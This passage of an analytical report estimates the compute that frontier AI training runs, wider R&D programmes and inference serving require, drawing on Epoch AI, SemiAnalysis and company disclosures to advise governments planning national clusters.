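| 8-bit, otherwise the same | 84,000 | 217,000 |
| 200 days, otherwise the same | 84,000 | 217,000 |
| 20% utilisation, otherwise the same | 293,000 | 761,000 |
| 8-bit and 270 days, at 35% | 31,000 | 80,000 |

Matching the last row would help a country with few chips, but it takes skill. DeepSeek did part of its training in 8-bit but reached only 17% of the 8-bit peak, which is no more arithmetic per chip than is assumed for the reference run.

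Precision also explains why published chip counts for similar runs differ so much. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and that a run a hundred times the size of GPT-4's would take 800,000 H100s for months. The second chip count is four times the first. A hundred times GPT-4 is about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, so the size of the run accounts for a factor of two. The other factor of two would be expected if the first figure is for 8-bit training and the second for 16-bit. Josh You expected no new run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027, but if OpenAI trained Astra mostly in 8-bit, it probably reached that scale in 2026.

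### Two trends in opposite directions

Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (with a 90% interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) attributes this growth to more chips, longer runs and better chips. Costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year.

Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach any fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about three a year, as developers find better designs, training methods and data. This rate is much less certain, and Epoch AI gives a range of two to six. It also depends on which model is used as the starting point. If the first model to reach some level used much more compute than it needed, others will match it with far less within months, and progress will look very fast.

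Starting from a run the size of Grok 4's, the central rates imply:

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e to match the original model | 167,000 | 56,000 | 19,000 |
| H100e to train at the new frontier | 167,000 | 836,000 | 4.2 million |

A country that buys 167,000 H100e and then stops will therefore train better models every year but fall further behind the leaders, who also benefit from the better methods. Each year the leaders use five times as much compute and use it three times as efficiently, which is equivalent to a fifteenfold increase in compute.

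The largest training runs may no longer be growing fivefold a year. GPT-6 Astra came 14 months after Grok 4, and at that pace the largest run should have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Even the generous estimate for Astra is little more than half of that. OpenAI's largest runs have grown about threefold a year since GPT-4 (March 2023, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP). This evidence is inconclusive because it rests on two or three models, Grok 4 may have been ahead of the trend, and another company may have trained a bigger model without disclosing it. But a slowdown would make sense, because the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's count. If runs grew fivefold a year, the share of new chips they need would double each year.

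OpenAI's next model will train on 400,000 chips, according to Huang, who gave no date. If these are GB200s, they equal about a million H100e and could supply 3 × 10^27 FLOP in a reference run, or twice as much in 8-bit. Infobae puts the power at 1.2 gigawatts, including cooling, and Epoch AI's figures for the GB200 give nearly the same result.

### How long a run can last

A developer short of chips can train for longer. Epoch AI finds that training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. The limit on training time is economic, because a developer must keep the methods, and usually the chips, it started with until the run ends. A rival that starts later can use better methods and chips, and may finish at the same time with a better model.

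One can work out roughly where the limit lies. Suppose that a developer has fixed the release date and is choosing how many years before it, T, to start. A longer run gives the chips more time to compute, in proportion to T. But methods improve 3-fold a year and the computing power that a dollar buys improves 1.35-fold, together a factor of 4.05, so starting T years early costs a factor of 4.05^T. The value of the run is proportional to:

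T ÷ 4.05^T

This is largest when T = 1 ÷ ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch AI gets the same median, with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months, and expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027. If methods improved only twofold a year, the best length would be about a year.

The curve is quite flat near its peak. A six-month run achieves 94% of the maximum and a 100-day run 71%. Going from 100 days to 8.6 months multiplies the FLOP by 2.6 but the value of the result by only 1.4. A government that already owns its chips gives up better methods by starting early, but not better hardware, so its best run length is about 11 months. A country that makes up for a small cluster with a nine-month run will still finish with methods that others have improved by a factor of 2.3 during the run.

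Once runs stop getting longer, clusters have to grow faster. Increasing compute fivefold each year requires clusters to become 3.6 times as fast each year if training time grows by a factor of 1.4 annually, and five times as fast if it stays constant. Developers can build clusters more quickly, add new chips during a run, or spread a run over several sites. If Infobae's figure of 90 to 120 days for Astra is right, OpenAI is still far from the limit on run length. That figure is close to the 90 to 100 days that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated for GPT-4 from leaked data.

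The largest sites could handle bigger training runs than companies do now. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has about 1.5 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, and a reference run on all of it would yield 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-size runs a month by the end of 2027, which is also close to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Companies hold back because they need the same chips for customers and for research. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 by You's estimate, and he thought that tying up half of them for three months would have been "pretty irresponsible".

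### When less compute made the better model

In August 2025, OpenAI broke with its past practice by releasing GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5, which had come out in February. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how reinforcement learning made this possible. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it (post-training). They then found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning could replace roughly nine tenths of the pre-training at equal performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

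OpenAI could have applied the new technique to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model, but according to Epoch AI, that would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and good training tasks, which somebody has to design. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and OpenAI was in a hurry. OpenAI still probably spent more in total on developing GPT-5, including experiments, than on GPT-4.5.

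Figures Kaplan published in December 2026 show the effect. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The capability score combines many benchmarks and is Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
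| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had by far the best pre-training of the four models but ranked third. GPT-4o and o1 scored more than 15 points apart, although their loss was practically the same.

Large pre-training runs still matter. Epoch AI predicted in the same article that the savings would be temporary. It said post-training compute was growing about tenfold every four months and at that rate would soon match pre-training compute, after which developers would have to scale up both. It expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's statement that Astra was its largest run ever supports this prediction. OpenAI's loss figures are also consistent with it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the newest models below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads the full series as nearly flat from GPT-4 to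 GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and then improving steeply up to GPT-6.2. He also relays a worry that the steepness is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it tested on rather little text. Better methods also lower loss, so a lower loss does not necessarily mean that a model took more compute.

The episode is mildly encouraging for a government. In 2025 a developer with good methods could beat one with more chips. Similarly, Grok 4 was not clearly better than Claude Opus 4, which took perhaps a third as much compute. But the developers with good methods still had plenty of chips by any national standard, and they went back to larger runs as soon as they had the hardware.

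### Why a fixed number stops marking the frontier

A frontier training run now takes around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the EU AI Act's figure of 10^25. When the EU was drafting the Act, a threshold such as 10^25 FLOP identified the best models. GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, had taken twice that. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute at the time, and more compute fairly reliably meant a more capable model.

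Models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP are also becoming more common. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counts only notable models and treats all versions of one base model as a single model, so a regulator who counts every release will find more.

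Few of these models will be near the frontier. In Epoch AI's median projection, only 11 of the notable models released in 2030 come within a factor of ten of the largest run. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, another Epoch AI forecast, estimates that data centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could by then support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used between 1/100 and 1/3,000 as much compute.

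Kaplan's disclosure suggests that a compute threshold can also miss capable models. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, they fall below the threshold that California and South Korea use, although several are more capable than Grok 3, which is above it. For the same reason, 10^26 FLOP would be an unreliable target for a government planning a national cluster. The 33,000 H100e needed for such a run would be more than enough to train many of Anthropic's recent models, if the government also had Anthropic's methods, but far too few for a run like Astra's.

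## How much compute does a frontier developer need beyond the final run?

The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra cover only the final run, which produces the model a company releases. At the three companies Denain and Wu examined, final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending on research and development (R&D) compute, meaning all compute not used to serve customers.

### What else uses the chips

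Much of the compute beyond the final run goes to experiments. Researchers train small models to compare designs, data and training methods, then repeat the promising trials at larger sizes, because an improvement in a small model may disappear in a large one. The company commits a big cluster for months only after these trials. Developers also use chips to generate synthetic data, do basic research, and train models that they never release. For example, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, but never released it.

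Spending on experiments can grow even when the final run shrinks, as happened with GPT-5. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025.

### The final run's share of the bill

The 2024 figure comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September. They listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was amortised over "multiple years", so it was one year's share of a larger bill. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research bill $2 billion and total R&D compute (training plus research) $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the bill over four years, the total would be $7 billion.

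Epoch AI added up the costs of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. GPT-4.5 was by far the most expensive. Epoch AI assumed that its run took 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of these ranges gives a cost of roughly $390 million. All the final runs together cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion estimate for R&D compute. If R&D compute cost $7 billion, the share was about 7%.

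One company in one year could be an exception. But in January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in Hong Kong and had to disclose what they spent on R&D compute. They also publish most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate the final runs. They compared a year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and release. To convert each model's training compute into dollars, they used this equation:

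cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds per hour) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu assumed that pre-training ran at 15% to 35% utilisation and cost $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, so even when they knew a model's training compute exactly, its cost was uncertain by a factor of more than four. For example, the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, which is not in their study, would cost from $4 million to more than $18 million under these assumptions.

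They dealt with this by simulation. A program drew 50,000 combinations of utilisation and price, and of training compute for models whose makers had not disclosed enough, and calculated the total cost for each. Every draw applied the same utilisation and price to all models, because Denain and Wu think these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Errors therefore do not cancel out between models, which keeps the ranges wide. The central results were:

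| Company | R&D compute spending | Share of final runs | R&D compute spending per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |

The share of MiniMax's R&D compute that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not disclose enough to determine the model's training compute, and Denain and Wu estimate that training cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because Hailuo earned about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but still counts the experiments behind them. If video used a third of R&D compute, in line with its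 share of revenue, final runs would make up about 18% of the remainder.

The spending totals are also doubtful. Denain and Wu give $141 million for MiniMax's twelve months to September 2025, but a separate Epoch AI breakdown gives $142 million for the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, the full year cost more and the final runs' share was below 22.6%. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high, because its total covers only computing services bought from other firms, not hardware it owned.

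All these are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP would be larger. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a long run does, because jobs fail, researchers stop to debug, and machines sit idle between trials. If the final run used a tenth of the chip-hours at 35% utilisation, and everything else ran at 15%, the final run would account for about a fifth of the FLOP. Spending is the better guide for a government deciding how many chips to buy, because it has to pay for idle chips too.

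### Can a follower skip the experiments?

If most R&D compute goes on finding out what works, a developer that learns this from other developers should save most of that compute. It can read their papers, pick up rumours, study how their models behave, or train its own model on their models' answers, which is called distillation. Even knowing that something is possible narrows the search. A follower that needed no experiments could have matched OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

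Such a follower would put a larger share of its R&D compute into final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. Z.ai was also behind the frontier but does not fit, because it spent about seven dollars on other R&D compute for every dollar on final runs, close to OpenAI's nine. The gap between MiniMax's share and Z.ai's also shrinks or disappears when Hailuo is left out. Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to settle the question.

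The share is also an imperfect test because a follower that saves on experiments and trains smaller models may end up with the same share as the leader. In absolute terms, both Chinese companies spent far less than OpenAI. Z.ai's R&D compute cost about 4% as much as OpenAI's, and MiniMax's about 3%. But GPT-4.5's final run alone probably cost more than the two companies' R&D compute combined, so their budgets are weak evidence of what it would cost to catch up with the largest models.

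MiniMax's R&D expenses, including staff, have since risen from $124.3 million in the first half of 2025 to $296.9 million in the first half of 2026 (MiniMax, 2026). The company attributed the increase mainly to cloud services for training, as it updated its models more often. A government that budgeted only for a final run would be assuming savings that neither follower achieved, because even MiniMax spent more than three quarters of its R&D compute budget on work other than final runs.

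### How many chips OpenAI and Anthropic have

A developer's whole fleet also has to handle inference. OpenAI rents nearly all its chips from cloud companies and does not publish how many there are, but it has disclosed that they could draw 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The 1.9 gigawatts of IT power would support 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

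To narrow this range, Epoch AI reconstructs the mix of chips. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on multi-year contracts, so those it added in 2024 were still in use in 2025. This lets Epoch AI match each year's added power to what Nvidia was selling at the time, with a lag of half a quarter to two quarters for installation. For example, if OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of H100s (1,500 watts each) and A100s (1,000 watts each), Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to H100s and 40 to A100s. It would then divide each figure by the power per chip to estimate the number of chips.

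Epoch AI then varies the uncertain inputs in its model. OpenAI rounded its figures, so each may be off by up to 50 megawatts. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that the figures refer to facility power. It also allows for errors in OpenAI's count, which it thinks is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. This helps raise the median for the end of 2025 to 1.95 gigawatts. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

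Epoch AI checked the power-based estimate against OpenAI's spending on cloud compute, which press reports put at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Spending rose throughout 2025, so Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's annual rate of spending by December and divided it by the cost of renting one H100e for a year. This gives 1.64 million H100e, with an interval from 1.14 to 2.41 million. If growth was steady, the December rate was about $24 billion a year, which implies a price of about $1.70 per H100e-hour. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 506,000 H100e based on spending and 384,000 based on power.

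OpenAI may have spent more than those reports indicated. Technology writer Ed Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* reports from audited accounts that the company paid Microsoft alone $17.2 billion in 2025, including $10.59 billion for R&D. Epoch AI had estimated that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute from all suppliers, half of its total compute spending. Some of the money paid to Microsoft may have been for things other than compute. If most of it was for compute, the spending method would give a larger fleet, and R&D would have used more than half of it.

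For Anthropic, the best power figure comes from its rival. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as Tangermann, in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, reports. Epoch AI allows for anything from 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It estimates that about half of this power went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide some 754 H100e per megawatt, and the rest to Nvidia and Google chips, which provide about 977. The blend comes to 865:

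1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The interval runs from 842,000 to 1.72 million H100e. The Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e by itself, and Anthropic rented many chips elsewhere, so a total above a million is plausible. Anthropic's spending is harder to reconcile with the memo. It spent $7.3 billion on compute in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is less than half of what OpenAI spent, for about three quarters as much power. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, and it probably pays less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI does for Nvidia's.

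Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers three other developers. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain, because Epoch AI had to guess how their parent companies divide chips between frontier AI and uses such as choosing advertisements.

| Developer | End of 2024 (million H100e) | End of 2025 (million H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
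| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

### Growth in 2026

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% of this went on serving paying customers, and at least 66% went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, an annual rate of close to $40 billion.

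These sums no longer convert reliably into numbers of chips, because prices now vary so much. For example, SpaceX agreed to rent about 280,000 H100e to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.70 implied for OpenAI in 2025. A budget of $40 billion a year pays for 2.7 million H100e at $1.70 but only 1.0 million at $4.50, which is fewer than Anthropic probably had at the start of the year.

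Power capacity is a better guide to how much compute a developer has. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If all the capacity OpenAI added that year used GB200s, it would have the equivalent of 5.5 to 6.7 million H100s. OpenAI has also announced that it reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States, but that total includes capacity it had only recently contracted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

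### From one run to a lasting programme

A reference run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 330,000 H100e. If final runs use a tenth of R&D compute, it might seem that a national programme needs ten times as many chips. But the run lasts only 100 days, and researchers can use the same chips for experiments during the rest of the year. A programme that trains one such model a year therefore needs:

330,000 H100e × (100 ÷ 365) × R&D compute spending per dollar of final runs

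| Spending pattern | H100e for R&D | H100e if inference takes as much again |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Z.ai | 740,000 | 1.5 million |
| OpenAI in 2024 | 950,000 | 1.9 million |

For R&D alone, the programme needs a cluster 1.2 to 2.9 times the size needed for the final run. With MiniMax's pattern, researchers would have only about 70,000 H100e during the 100 days of the final run. A developer that also serves customers on OpenAI's scale would need 2.4 to 5.7 times the original cluster (last column), assuming inference takes about half of its compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 900,000 H100e for R&D at the end of 2025, close to the highest R&D figure in the table.

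The programme also has to grow. OpenAI's largest runs have grown about threefold a year, and at that pace R&D would need 1.2 to 2.9 million H100e one year later. A government that had bought 330,000 H100e for its first run would then have between a ninth and a quarter of what it needed.

The true multiplier could lie well outside this range. R&D compute cost OpenAI about 10 times as much as its final runs if it spread its research bill over two years, but about 15 times as much if it spread the bill over four years. For MiniMax without Hailuo, the 90% interval is 4 to 16. The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 may also have changed the ratio. Anthropic's filing is the most recent evidence from a leading developer, but it does not separate final runs from the company's other R&D compute.

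## How many users can a given number of chips serve?

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips can serve about 125,000 people who each send a fairly short request every five minutes, or about 300 AI agents that work with long texts and never pause. Both figures follow from one estimate, for one model on the same hardware, and tests on real machines scatter widely around them. (Blackwell is the generation of chips that includes the GB200 and the GB300.)

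Peak arithmetic speed alone gives too high an estimate of how many tokens a rack of chips can write. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. At two operations per active parameter (2N), each token takes 64 billion operations. A GB200 rack has a peak speed of 720 × 10^15 operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, enough for 11 million tokens per second. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the rack would write only about 400,000 tokens per second for users with typical requests. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) lists other possible limits on inference: memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units), the links between chips, and fixed delays.

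### Reading the request and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the request's tokens in parallel, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. For each token, they also store intermediate results called keys and values, which attention will need for later tokens. This store is the KV cache. Without it, the chips would process the whole text again for every new token. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, so a request of 8,000 tokens takes up 280 megabytes.

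In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips have to read the model's parameters and the user's KV cache from memory. At four bits each, Kimi K2.6's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A GB200 rack can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, so reading all the parameters once takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's next token takes a tiny fraction of that time.

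Operators therefore batch requests, so that the chips read the parameters once and use them to calculate the next token of several hundred answers. Batching doesn't reduce how much the chips read from the KV caches, since each user has a separate one. In a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2.6, a small batch needs only some of the experts, but with about a hundred users the chips have to read nearly all of them at every step.

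### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI assumes that each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, slightly more than the averages on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. It also assumes that users want at least 35 tokens per second. In each stage the chips calculate and move data at the same time, so the slower of the two jobs sets the pace:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data)

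With B requests in the batch, the times in milliseconds are:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Most of these numbers are easy to reproduce. For prefill, 64 billion operations per token times 8,000 tokens, divided by the rack's peak speed, gives 0.7 milliseconds, and attention adds the rest. For decode, the chips read the parameters and each user's cache a thousand times, and each read of the parameters takes 0.868 milliseconds. Arithmetic limits prefill at practically any batch size, and memory bandwidth limits decode.

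This means that each stage leaves idle the part of the chip that the other one needs. Operators exploit this with chunked prefill: while the chips wait for memory during decode, their spare arithmetic units start on the next batch of requests. The whole batch then takes as long as all the arithmetic or all the data movement, whichever is longer:

time for the batch ≈ max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

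The two terms are equal when B is 869. Below that number, extra users add little time, because one read of the parameters serves all of them. Above it, arithmetic is the bottleneck and the rack produces no more tokens in total, so each additional user slows down the others.

| Requests in the batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
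| 400 | 374,000 | 940 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 1,740 | 667,000 | 380 |

The turning point is approximate because Epoch AI puts the arithmetic of decode at 0.3 × B in one passage and 0.5 × B in the combined formula. The lower value would move the turning point to about 1,100 requests.

Most large providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that match its own output. Each correct guess saves one reading of the parameters. With the best current software, this roughly triples decoding throughput at a given batch size but does not speed up prefill, so the overall gain is between 1.6-fold and twofold. The gain disappears once arithmetic is the bottleneck, because checking guesses also takes arithmetic. On a busy rack, speculative decoding mainly lets the operator reach full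 throughput with fewer simultaneous users.

No real system reaches these speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI used 111 runs from InferenceX, a public benchmark in which SemiAnalysis tests models on many kinds of chip and, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, publishes the code and log of every run. The 111 runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. Epoch AI looked for the three values that best reconciled its formulas with the measured times:

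- Chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed.
- They achieve 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. This is lower than Epoch AI expected, but it includes the time for sending data between chips, which the formulas ignore.
- Each decoding step takes an extra 5 milliseconds, whatever the batch size.

With these corrections, a GB200 rack can produce an estimated 400,000 output tokens, or 400 finished requests, per second. If every user gets the minimum of 35 tokens per second, the rack can serve 11,400 people at once, about 160 per chip. The rack total is much higher than 870 because real systems need bigger batches to spread the fixed delay over more users.

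Three things reduce the rate from 11 million tokens per second to 400,000. The chips have to read eight tokens for each one they write, which leaves 1.25 million. Attention cuts that to 667,000, and inefficiency accounts for the rest. Memory bandwidth doesn't limit the rate because the batch is large enough. With few users it would matter, and the fixed delay would matter even more. At 5 milliseconds per step, a single user without speculative decoding gets at most 200 tokens per second from a rack that can write 400,000, so a small office with its own rack would waste nearly all of its capacity.

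### Longer requests

Epoch AI applied the same method to all the Blackwell racks that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025, about 27,000 with GB200s and 21,000 with GB300s. The first two columns below show its results, and the others show those results divided by the total of 48,000 racks.

| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, worldwide | Output tokens per second, average rack | People per rack, at one request every five minutes |
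|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 420,000 | 125,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 125,000 | 38,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 10,400 | 3,100 |

Making requests 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. Multiplying tokens by parameters takes 16 times as much arithmetic, but attention takes 256 times as much, because its arithmetic grows with the square of the length. With 25,000 input tokens, arithmetic also becomes the bottleneck at 130 requests instead of about 870.

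An agent writing software sends requests of about 25,000 tokens on average, and long coding sessions reach several hundred thousand. Agents also send requests much more often than people do, because they call the model again after every step. An agent that continuously writes 35 tokens per second takes as much capacity as ten people who each send a 1,000-token request every five minutes. With 128,000 input tokens per request, the average rack could run only about 300 such agents at once.

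This estimate treats every request as new, but most of an agent's input repeats earlier requests. After an agent reads a file and runs a test, its next request contains the entire history plus a few new lines. If the operator has kept the KV cache, the chips need to process only the new lines. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes AgentX, a test that replays recorded coding sessions. Its median request has 140,000 input tokens, but a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of them, leaving about 1,100 to process. In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report hit rates above 95% and say that long agent sessions now make up most of the traffic of commercial services. The worldwide figure of 500 million tokens per second is therefore probably much too low for operators who manage their caches well.

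This reduces arithmetic but takes more memory. A cache of 128,000 tokens for Kimi K2.6 takes 4.5 gigabytes, and a GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, of which the model fills half a terabyte. That leaves room for about 2,900 sessions, including those of agents waiting for a program to finish. Operators can move idle caches to cheaper storage and fetch them back. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test of this by WEKA, which sells storage systems, and the cloud company Nebius, on a server with eight B300 chips and 512 active coding sessions. With fast memory alone, 60% of the prefill work repeated earlier work, and only 44% of successful requests got their first token within five seconds. With extra storage for the caches, 97% did, and each chip generated 3.7 times as many tokens. So two governments with identical chips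 could serve very different numbers of agents, depending on what storage they bought.

### What tests on real hardware give

Any measured throughput depends on how fast each user gets an answer, so a supplier can truthfully advertise very different figures for the same system. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's throughput from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Nexithon Technologies gives an example with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With five requests at a time, the system generated 161 tokens per second for each user, and nearly all users received their first token within a fifth of a second. With 1,536 requests, it generated 60 times as many tokens in total, but each user got only 32 per second, and one in ten waited more than nine seconds for the first token.

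A buyer is better off asking for goodput than throughput. Goodput is the number of requests per second that finish within stated time limits. As load increases, goodput can fall while throughput keeps rising, because the system accepts more requests than it can answer in time.

The published results for recent Nvidia chips, per chip, look like this:

| Source | Model and hardware | Speed for each user (tokens per second) | Output tokens per second per chip |
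|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | Kimi K2.6, GB200 rack | at least 35 | 5,600 |
| NVIDIA | DeepSeek-R1, GB200 rack | not given | 6,750 |
| SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200 | 75 | 255 |
| SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek V4 Pro, B200 | 100 | 117 |
| NVIDIA | Kimi K3, agent tasks, 48 GB300s | 56 | 46 |
| NVIDIA | Kimi K3, agent tasks, 32 Vera Rubin chips | 50 | 1,290 |

The DeepSeek-R1 result comes from NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a list of scores on the industry benchmark MLPerf. It is the only result in the table that supports Epoch AI's estimate, but the test conditions were easier, with mainly reasoning problems and short prompts. The same list shows that 2N predicts throughput poorly. Llama 3.1 405B has 11 times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-R1, but the same rack generated only 1/31 as many tokens with it, though the Llama test uses much longer texts.

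The InferenceX results are far lower. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview*, a B200 generated 255 tokens per second with DeepSeek V4 Pro for requests of the same length as in Epoch AI's example, and 117 at the higher speed. Part of the gap arises because DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, its users got answers at more than twice the minimum speed, and B200s usually work in groups of eight instead of 72. These differences probably don't add up to a factor of more than 20. Before calibration, Epoch AI's formulas overestimated the InferenceX runs by a factor of five on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, but the largest Kimi runs Epoch AI could check against used much less than a full rack. The 400,000 figure is therefore an extrapolation, and planners should treat it as what a very well-run service with heavy traffic might achieve.

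NVIDIA (2026) published results for agents from a newer version of MLPerf, in which the typical session grows from 30,000 tokens to 200,000. With Kimi K3, the successor to the K2 models, 48 GB300s handled 48 queries at once, one per chip, at just over 50 tokens per second each. In provisional results, 32 Vera Rubin chips handled 1,024. Throughput per chip was 28 times as high on Vera Rubin, and a generation of hardware is unlikely to explain all of that difference. NVIDIA published the comparison to promote the newer product, and the GB300 result may reflect the software used in that test more than the chip.

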